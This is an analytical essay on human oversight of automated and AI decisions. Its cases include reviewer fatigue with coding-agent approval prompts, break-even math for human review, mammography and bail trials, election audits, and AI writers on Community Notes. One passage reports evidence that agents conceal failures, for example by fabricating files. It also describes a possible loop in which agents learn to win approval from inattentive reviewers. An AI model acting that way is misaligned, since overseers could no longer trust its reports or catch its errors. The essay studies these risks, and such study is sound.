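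The Norwegian results are also harder to interpret because every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the study, and this ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case it would probably have had little effect on their skill. Neither study can therefore settle whether AI erodes skill. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for the same period, then compare how both groups perform without it.

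### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that nobody can test in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to watch it work. Currently this is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done. Plans, commands and explanations arrive faster than the user can read them, and approval becomes a habit. Because the agent does most of the work, the user also gets less practice at it, understands less of what they are approving and relies on shortcuts. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train new versions on them, the agents may become better at winning approval from people who aren't paying attention.

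The claim about habit has the best support. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands and apparently did worse as the prompts accumulated. But a decline within one session shows that oversight tires people, and they may be just as alert as before after a night's sleep. Fatigue is a different problem from a lasting loss of ability, and it is easier to remedy. Because the slogan covers both, evidence of fatigue can seem to support the claim of lasting loss.

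Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. The two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results, and both concern doctors who used AI as an aid while doing the examination themselves, rather than reviewing an agent's work. Someone who only reviews probably gets even less practice, so the loss could be greater, but neither study measured this. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. But essay-writing isn't oversight either, and brain connectivity doesn't show whether someone would notice a dangerous command. Developers' complaints that supervising agents is stultifying are a reason to expect inattention, but they don't measure lost skill.

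Mitchell and colleagues worry most about beginners, who may never acquire the skills that oversight requires. The worry is plausible because beginners, unlike experts, may have no earlier skill to regain through practice. The Norwegian trial offers little reassurance, because none of its doctors learned colonoscopy with AI from the first day. Even the "inexperienced" ones had performed at least 100 of the procedures before the trial started.

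Research on coding agents shows people taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests and that an agent would follow its plan. The second assumption makes the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans less reassuring, because a user who reads the plan carefully and then approves every command has good protection against a bad plan but little against an agent that departs from a good one. Taking shortcuts is also a sensible response to having too much to read, so it doesn't show that the developers had become worse at reviewing.

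The training loop is the most speculative part of the argument, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. They cite research in which users preferred models that agreed with them, and evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures, such as by fabricating files. These findings make the loop credible, but to establish it, someone would have to show that approvals from inattentive reviewers changed how a later model behaved.

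In a more ordinary loop, which needs no training, people click through prompts, the company notices, and it removes the prompts. This resembles the earlier worry about systems that treat repeated approvals as permission to stop asking. Anthropic had better grounds for its decision, because it also tested reviewers with planted errors instead of relying on the approval rate alone. Even so, users who had been reading every command will see far fewer of them unless they change the setting.

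One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is still under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These reasons suggest that adapting may be difficult, but not that people will fail. The Allegheny screeners did adapt. After the software arrived, their decisions moved closer to its scores but still depended on what they heard and read. But they had the advantage of already knowing the job, and their software produced one number per call.

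Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic agree that people tire of approving prompts, but they draw opposite conclusions. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign the reviewer's job around human attention, while Anthropic has given most of the job to a classifier. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

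A user whom the software calls back this way is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator. They may not have looked at the session for hours, and the prompts have returned because the agent keeps attempting things that look harmful. They should be less tired than a tester who has just answered 50 prompts, but they will probably know less about what the agent has been doing. The testers had been answering prompts throughout their sessions, so we can't infer from their 13.6 per cent catch rate how well such a user would do.

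## Does a person with a machine decide better than either alone?

A reviewer who catches half of a machine's errors can still make its results worse, because she will probably also reverse some correct decisions. Her review helps if the errors she corrects outweigh the ones she introduces, which is easy to work out for a yes-or-no decision.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the benefits software recommends either paying a claim or stopping it, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The software is wrong on a share *e* of claims. The caseworker reverses a share *c* of the wrong recommendations, which is her catch rate, and a share *f* of the right ones. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one always makes it right, and reversing a right one always makes it wrong. As a share of all claims, she repairs *e* × *c* and spoils (1 − *e*) × *f*, so her review reduces the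 number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose software gives the wrong recommendation on 30 of 1,000 claims. A caseworker catches 50 per cent of those errors but wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the 970 correct recommendations. She fixes 15 mistakes and adds about 19, so the office ends up with about 34 mistakes instead of 30. A catch rate of 50 per cent is generous, given that Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

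An office could use a simpler form of this condition without knowing any of the three rates. Every override either corrects a wrong decision on a claim or replaces a right one with a wrong one, so review helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. The office could check this by investigating a sample of overrides, without investigating any other claims.

Dividing both sides of the condition by *e* × *f* gives *c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. The right-hand side is the odds that the machine is correct, which rise steeply as the machine improves.

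| Machine's error rate | How many times larger *c* must be than *f* | Highest *f* at which review helps, if *c* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 3% | 32 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

The caseworker in the example helps as long as the software is wrong on more than about 3.8 per cent of claims. If a new version brings the error rate below that, her overrides start to do more harm than good, even though she is no worse at her job. She could avoid this by overriding less often, but only if she gave up more of her bad overrides than her good ones.

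The condition compares reviewed decisions with those the machine makes alone. Human-AI synergy also requires the caseworker and the software together to do better than the caseworker alone.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests for synergy across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports 370 effect sizes from these experiments as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results in units of their standard deviation. A positive *g* means the combination did better than what it was compared with.

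| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

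On average, people did much better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Both can be true because a person who is less accurate than the AI and takes only some of its advice can improve without matching it. Matching the better of the two is also a demanding standard, since an office may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better.

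Results differ most by whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, which rose to 69 per cent with the AI's help. They would have done better to copy the AI, and must have rejected at least four of its 73 right answers per 100 reviews. At classifying pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. To reach 90 per cent, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures, or at least 63 per cent of them.

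Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits Dratsch's mammography experiment, where the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. If it's right, review works best on tasks where the machine is weakest compared with the reviewer, and these become rarer as machines improve. The AI systems in these experiments are at least three years old. A repeat with current systems would probably include more tasks that the AI does better alone, which would tend to lower the average.

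The gain for creative tasks could easily be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally between a person and a machine. For example, the editor of a hotel guide knows that a hotel's pool is unfenced, and her drafting tool can write the routine sentences around that fact. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether dividing the work helped.

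The results also varied widely between experiments, and the analysis left most of that variation unexplained. It included only experiments that scored the person and the machine each working alone, so it left out tasks that neither could do without the other.

### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these experiments make people look worse than they are. They went back to the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Participants were given the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74. Without that feedback, people can't learn when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

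Synergy tended to be higher in studies with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without (−0.17), although neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with *g* at 0.30 in studies with feedback and −0.31 in those without. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people may need to see that some explanations were wrong before they can tell good ones from bad.

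The evidence for the positive figure is thin. It comes from 24 effect sizes, and its 95 per cent credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. The negative figure is better supported, with 148 effect sizes and an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. The comparison is also correlational, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may therefore have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues checked the other study characteristics that Vaccaro had recorded, but they agree that only experiments that vary feedback could show whether it causes the difference.

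In three studies that kept records of every case, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had useful signals about its performance. That improves accuracy, but people who only copy a better AI can at most match it. To beat the AI, they also have to learn which of its answers to reject.

Even if Berger and colleagues are right that feedback helps with birds, it may not be available where people most need it. Caseworkers and bail judges seldom find out whether their decisions were right.

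### One radiologist instead of two

The best evidence from real work comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each woman's images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how, in the other group, software rated the risk of each examination. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

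Radiologists still interpreted every woman's images, and the AI software could not clear anyone without them. The software took over only the decision whether a second radiologist would look. This reduced the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

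*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was not more than 20 per cent higher. The upper limit of 18 per cent just meets that standard, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

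Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers that appeared by the end of this period, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Finding more cancers without more false alarms is an achievement, but the 80.5 per cent figure needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years, so the benefit to those women depends on how much harm the cancers would have done later. The expert panel is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

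This seems at odds with the British experiment, in which readers using an AI tool overlooked more of the cancers that the tool had missed. Both results could be true, because a tool can draw attention away from a few cancers and towards a larger number of others. The British researchers had deliberately filled their test with cancers the tool had missed, whereas the Swedish trial took cases as they arrived.

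MASAI is good evidence that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it. But the trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It also tested the risk rating and the detection help together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### Judges with and without a score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested what happens when a judge receives a risk score. The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. Court staff calculated the score, called the Public Safety Assessment, for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case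 number was even. The score uses age and criminal history to rate the risks that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and it comes with a bail recommendation. The judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

In the first 1,891 cases, the score made almost no difference to how many people had to post bail. The judge released 705 of 943 people on a promise to return to court when the score was not shown, and 705 of 948 when it was. The judge did agree with the recommendation slightly more often after seeing it, in about 75 per cent of cases instead of 70.

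Counting the judge's mistakes is harder, because once the judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, partly solve this problem using the random assignment. The two groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would commit a crime if released on a promise. The researchers can count the people in each group whom the judge released on a promise and the police later arrested. If they make up a smaller proportion of one group, the judge must have required bail from more of the people in that group who would have committed a crime. This gives the difference between the groups' error rates, but not the rates themselves.

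Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the judge's decisions with and without the score. The judge also showed no particular skill in choosing when to override it. Following the score automatically would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge required it in only 25 per cent without the score. Much of the extra bail would have been imposed on people who would have caused no trouble. An open-source language model, Llama 3, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

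By contrast, another study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. A random override is as likely to reverse a right recommendation as a wrong one, so *c* equals *f*, and review helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. The study also found that the remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

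The two studies looked at different courts and used different methods, so neither result refutes the other. Together they rule out a general claim that judges improve on risk scores, or that scores improve on judges. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### When discretion costs other people

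When the machine is more accurate, a person who uses her own judgement may harm other people. The caseworker in the first example adds about four mistakes per 1,000 claims. If her office handles 100,000 claims a year and everyone reviews them as she does, it will make about 440 extra wrong decisions a year. The caseworkers have more agency than if they copied the software, but the extra mistakes harm claimants and taxpayers. The office therefore needs a reason other than accuracy to let caseworkers decide.

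One reason is that the software may not reflect the values that ought to govern the decision. The break-even condition weighted both kinds of mistake equally, which few people would accept. Suppose all 15 of the caseworker's repairs restore payments to honest people, and all 19 of her mistakes let a dishonest claim through. If wrongly stopping someone's housing support is twice as bad as paying a dishonest claim, she prevents more harm than she causes, even though she increases the total number of errors.

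A second trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, shows how much can depend on such weights. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Triage Score* that the judges there were harsher than the score. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the score, a judge required cash bail although the score would have recommended release. With the score, this fell to 46.1 per cent. Accuracy alone can't show whether that was an improvement, because the answer also depends on how bad one thinks it is to demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The worse one thinks that is, the better the decisions made with the score look.

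The Utah researchers' results suggest that a known value is better written into the machine's decision rule than left to each judge. They calculated a simple rule for each set of costs, and as they raised the cost assigned to bail, the judges' decisions lost value much faster than the rule did. The comparison favours the rule, however, because the researchers refitted it to each set of costs while the judges' decisions stayed the same. A caseworker's discretion is easier to defend when the relevant reason is something nobody thought to write down, such as a claimant having moved four times to escape a violent partner.

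People may also protect an institution from *shared error*. A fault in one piece of software affects every claim it handles, while a hundred independent caseworkers will make different mistakes. Suppose a broken data feed raises the software's error rate from 3 to 30 per cent for a month. With the same catch rate of 50 per cent, the caseworker now corrects 150 of every 1,000 claims and introduces errors into 14. Her review adds about four mistakes per 1,000 claims in a normal month and removes 136 in a broken one. It reduces mistakes overall if the feed breaks in more than about one month in 32.

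This is an argument about accuracy over a longer period, and it depends heavily on the catch rate. If she caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the feed would have to be broken more than a third of the time for the argument to hold. Reviewers who see the machine's answer first are also less independent than the argument assumes. The call screeners in Allegheny County are the best evidence for the argument, since they partly made up for a real fault in the data, but they had their own information from the phone call.

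Accountability is a more familiar defence of keeping a person in the decision. Imai (2025) said in a talk, also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, that we may want to hold someone accountable, "rather than something". A claimant can demand reasons from a caseworker, and an office can discipline her. But a machine's recommendation can weaken that accountability. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the decision turns out badly, because some of the blame falls on the algorithm.

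The remaining defence concerns legitimacy, or who has the right to decide. A defendant might accept jail from a judge who has legal authority and has listened to his lawyer, yet reject the same decision from software that is right slightly more often. The judge doesn't have to be accurate for this defence to hold, but does have to do something that software doesn't. In the Utah trial, judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. A judge's authority still backed the decision, but the defendant had no more chance to be heard than if a machine had made it.

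The most serious reply is that all four defences are sound but none requires discretion over individual cases. Legislators could choose the weights and authorise the software, a named official could answer for its results, and auditors could look for faults that affect many claims at once. People would still control the purpose and the rules, while the software settled ordinary claims with fewer mistakes. If most caseworkers' overrides are as poor as those of most judges in Angelova's study, letting caseworkers override the software would mainly add errors.

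This reply is strong for routine claims where people agree on what counts as a mistake and someone can check the results. It is weaker for a claimant whose reason for moving isn't in any database, because auditors who study thousands of claims may never notice that her case was different. Someone has to be able to hear her reason and act on it, so caseworkers need discretion when they have evidence that the software lacks. This is a narrower power than overriding any score at will. The reply also depends on the office still employing people who can recognise a bad decision, which may be harder for caseworkers who no longer decide ordinary claims.

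## Which institutions keep people as participants?

An institution can give a machine most of the work and still keep people as participants if people control the standard the machine has to meet and can act when it fails to meet it. Election offices, Major League Baseball, the Community Notes programme on X, Wikipedia and Taiwan's public consultations all do this to some extent. They differ most in who can change the rules.

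| Institution | What the machine does | What people decide | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election audits | Counts every ballot | What a sample of the paper ballots says | Legislators and election officials |
| Major League Baseball | Tracks each pitch and settles appeals | Umpires make each call, and players choose which to appeal | A committee on which club owners have a majority |
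| Community Notes | Drafts many notes and calculates which have broad support | Volunteers rate the notes | X |
| Wikipedia | Flags suspect edits and undoes some of them | Volunteers write the articles and settle disputes | Mostly the volunteers |
| Online deliberation | Groups people's opinions or drafts a joint statement | Participants supply the opinions and vote | The organisers |

### Sixty-two paper ballots

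Scanners count most American ballots, and a faulty scanner could produce the wrong winner. A full hand count would reveal such an error, but it takes a lot of labour. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people instead read a random sample of the paper ballots and keep drawing more until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand.

Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, define the *risk limit* as the largest chance that an audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, an audit has at least a 95 per cent chance of ending in a full count if the reported winner actually lost. The chance that an announced winner actually lost is a different figure, because it also depends on how often scanners get elections wrong.

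The sample can be small. Suppose the scanners report that one candidate beat another by 55 to 45 per cent, a margin of 10 percentage points. In a *comparison audit*, officials compare each sampled ballot with the scanner's record of it. If the reported winner didn't win, scanning errors must account for the whole margin. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to the margin, by turning a vote for the other candidate into a vote for the reported winner. At least 5 per cent of the records must therefore be wrong, so a randomly drawn ballot has at most a 95 per cent chance of matching its record. The chance that *n* randomly drawn ballots all match is at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 59 ballots.

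In practice auditors draw slightly more, because they don't want one stray error to force a full count. The usual method relies on a result called the Kaplan–Markov inequality, which a set of Berkeley course notes, *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, covers in detail. It includes an allowance for errors, *γ*, which auditors commonly set at 1.039. If every ballot matches, the number they need is approximately

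*n* = 2*γ* × ln(1/*α*) / *m*

where *α* is the risk limit. For a margin of 10 per cent and a risk limit of 5 per cent, this comes to about 62 ballots. If the scanner recorded a vote for the winner on one sampled ballot and the paper shows no vote, the auditors need about 75. If the paper shows a vote for the loser, they need about 128. A margin of 1 per cent would require over 600 ballots even with no errors. The size of the electorate hardly matters, so 62 ballots could be enough for a large county or a whole state.

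Not every election office can run a comparison audit. Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020), a guide from an American group that monitors voting technology, notes that older systems generally don't export even the subtotals for batches of ballots in a usable format. Auditors can still judge the result from a sample of paper ballots alone, but they would need about 600 of them for the 10 per cent margin instead of 62.

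By Douer and Meyer's measure, the auditors' share of the outcome is close to zero, since the paper ballots nearly always confirm the reported winner. The auditors are still participants, because the paper is the standard and their reading of it overrides the scanner's. Verified Voting's *What is a risk-limiting audit?* contrasts this with procedures that only rescan the ballots, which could repeat the original fault. The work also suits human attention. Anthropic's testers got worse at catching dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but auditors may need to check only 62 ballots when the result is clear. In Colorado, which ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017, auditors enter what they see on each ballot before software compares it with the scanner's record, so they judge without first seeing the machine's answer.

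Auditing paper ballots is weakest as a safeguard where a machine also marks the ballots. In some polling places, voters choose on a touchscreen and a printer produces the ballot. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested such machines in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), using a mock election in which the printer changed one vote on each ballot. Without special prompting, only 40 per cent of voters looked over the printout and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. An audit can't find this error because it compares the scanner's record with the printed ballot, which was already wrong.

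### Two appeals in a baseball game

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind him judges whether it crossed the strike zone, an imaginary area over home plate. Since the start of the 2026 season, Major League Baseball has let the batter, catcher or pitcher appeal to a camera-based tracking system, whose reading is final. The player has to decide whether to appeal within a couple of seconds and without advice from the bench. Each team starts with two appeals and keeps any that it wins, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

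Players made 10,557 appeals during the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and won 5,686 of them, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. This 54 per cent success rate is a poor measure of how often umpires are wrong, because players appeal the calls that look wrong to them. CBS Sports calculated that players appealed 2.6 per cent of ball and strike calls in the first three weeks. At a 54 per cent success rate, the system would have reversed about 1.4 per cent of all such calls. All other calls stood, including any mistakes that nobody appealed.

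Choosing when to appeal is a new kind of judgement. Catchers won 59 per cent of their appeals, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent. Catchers have the best view, while batters sometimes appeal out of frustration. Among catchers with at least 75 appeals, J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81 per cent and the least successful won 47 per cent, a gap that looks too large to be luck alone. The season's totals suggest that the average team lost only about one appeal per game, although it could have lost two. Players seem to save appeals for important moments, which requires judging the state of the game as well as the pitch. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams appealed more often in the playoffs and batters won a larger share.

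Umpires make each call before anyone knows what the cameras recorded, so the machine's reading can't anchor their judgement. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, saw a machine's suggestion beside the image. Dave Roberts, who manages the Los Angeles Dodgers, thinks umpires also concentrate harder now because they don't want to be embarrassed by a reversal. That is one manager's impression, and reversal rates alone couldn't confirm it because players are learning too.

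The umpires have lost more control over how the strike zone is defined than over individual calls. Cameras need an exact zone, so the league defined one as a rectangle the width of home plate, reaching from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. The committee that approved the system in 2025 had six club owners, four players and one umpire. Umpires had traditionally called a rounder zone and adjusted it slightly depending on the count. An umpire who keeps losing appeals over pitches at the corners has a strong reason to call the rectangle instead, and in time he may mainly be predicting what the cameras will show.

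Wimbledon went further in 2025 by replacing all its line judges with electronic line calling. During a fourth-round match on Centre Court, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was a point away from winning a game when Sonay Kartal hit a ball that landed clearly out. The system made no call, because an operator had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court. The umpire stopped play and ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the point and then the game, but she won the match.

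The umpire was allowed to call the ball himself if the system failed, and Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he had seen it out. If so, he had the power and the evidence to make the right call but didn't make it. That resembles Bainbridge's operator, who has to step in suddenly after the machine has been doing the job, though one incident can't show how often umpires would hesitate. The organisers responded by removing operators' ability to switch off the tracking during a match. This makes the same fault less likely, but gives umpires no more practice in calling lines. In baseball, the umpire would already have called the pitch if the cameras failed, so the game could continue under that call.

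### Volunteers who rate what machines write

Community Notes attaches short, sourced corrections to misleading posts on X. It relies on judgement in almost the opposite way from baseball, because machines now write many of the first drafts and people decide which are published. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

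X's algorithm puts this requirement into practice by modelling each rating as

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

where *μ* is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater tends to be. The values *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support. The note's own score, *i*ₙ, rises only when people like the note more than their viewpoints would predict, and it has to be high for the note to appear.

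*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. R Street, an American think tank, counted 93 AI notes that month and 8,109 in February 2026 in its study *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes that readers saw, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

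Most of this power has gone to X, although Indicator described it as passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the Community Writer, a program they built at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that appeared. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, also reports that X runs the six dominant AI writers. The company now both sets the rules and writes the most notes, although it has released the Community Writer's code, and the program has to use the same public interface and pass the same ratings as its competitors.

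Readers do get more corrections. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes appearing each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. Human volunteers kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during the seven months R Street studied, so the AI notes seem to have added to theirs rather than replaced them.

It is less clear whether the AI notes are better. R Street found that 18.0 per cent of them appeared, compared with 8.9 per cent of human notes. But AI writers choose their posts, and X limits how many notes they can submit if too few succeed, which rewards avoiding difficult ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer and found that 13.1 per cent of its notes appeared, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human notes in their sample. The AI writer submitted its notes later than people did, so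 they received fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. Even so, it had a higher success rate than 85 per cent of individual human writers.

The volunteers' most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. In R Street's data, half of all "not helpful" ratings on AI notes gave this reason. One note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Another gave a precise source for a clip that was obviously entertainment. Human raters can still recognise and reject such notes, which is the kind of judgement the programme was meant to keep.

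Volunteers now judge a selection that a machine has prepared. The Community Writer uses models trained on past ratings to predict which posts deserve a note and which drafts volunteers will like, and discards the rest. It also withdraws its own notes if early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings, although a note needs about ten to appear. This saves volunteers a lot of reading. In June, its notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings but made up more than half of the notes that appeared. However, volunteers increasingly choose from drafts that a model has selected because people like them are likely to approve.

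Among posts with a visible note in June, 42 per cent had no note from a human writer. Miller and colleagues infer that people found the AI's note helpful and saw no reason to write another. Some may have arrived too late, since the Community Writer submitted first on 60 per cent of the posts where both it and somebody else wrote a note. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* reports that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4 per cent and that the worldwide community shrank in 2025. AI writers were introduced only that September, so they can't explain much of the decline, but a smaller community has fewer people to notice what AI notes leave out.

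From February 2026, X also let experienced contributors ask an AI system for a draft note, which others rated and commented on before the AI revised it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that only 1.8 per cent of these collaborative notes appeared, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those by people alone. The feedback improved the drafts, but the typical collaborative note attracted five raters, compared with 23 for a human note, and only 41 per cent of those who rated a first version rated the second. Most collaborative notes were also on posts with no other note, which may have been harder to write about or less widely seen.

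Contributors to the collaborative notes had less say over the text than a volunteer who writes a note alone. They could suggest changes, but the AI system decided which to adopt. It took up 37.7 per cent of criticisms of its sources and 1.2 per cent of comments that expressed a value judgement.

Community Notes works worst on the claims that divide people most. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that 93.1 per cent of the posts it examined with false claims about the American elections of November 2026 had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. DiResta, who studies election rumours, says that people and AI systems both submitted notes on false claims of vote-rigging in the Los Angeles mayoral race. None of the notes passed the rating stage, even though the Associated Press, the state's governor and law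 enforcement had disputed the claims.

More AI writers can't remove this obstacle, because they add proposals and what's lacking is agreement. Better wording may help in milder cases. R Street found that 15.8 per cent of AI notes on political subjects appeared, compared with 5.7 per cent of human ones, and raters found the AI notes less argumentative. But X lets AI writers submit more notes if they succeed more often, which encourages them to choose easier subjects. A writer with a net success rate of 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500. DiResta built her program to correct election rumours, then had it write about health as well to improve its numbers, and its note on what causes body odour did well.

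Volunteers on Community Notes can inspect the algorithm's code but can't vote to change it. If they wanted a different rule for election rumours, or a cap on the share of notes from X's own program, they would have to persuade the company.

### Rules that the editors write

Wikipedia's volunteers have much more control over the machines they work with. Programs such as ClueBot NG, which has run since 2010, use machine learning to undo likely vandalism within seconds, and other classifiers flag doubtful edits for a person to examine. People are on the loop for ClueBot NG's reversals, since nobody approves each one beforehand. But volunteers must authorise such a program before it runs, can stop it if it malfunctions, and can restore an edit it wrongly removed.

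In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, published an AI strategy titled *Our new AI strategy puts Wikipedia's humans first*. The Foundation promised to use AI for repetitive work, such as finding background information and translating, so that editors would have more time for judgement and discussion. In June, it planned to show some mobile readers AI-written summaries at the top of articles, but paused the trial after editors objected strongly. The pause is better evidence than the strategy that editors are participants, because it shows that they could stop a product the institution wanted.

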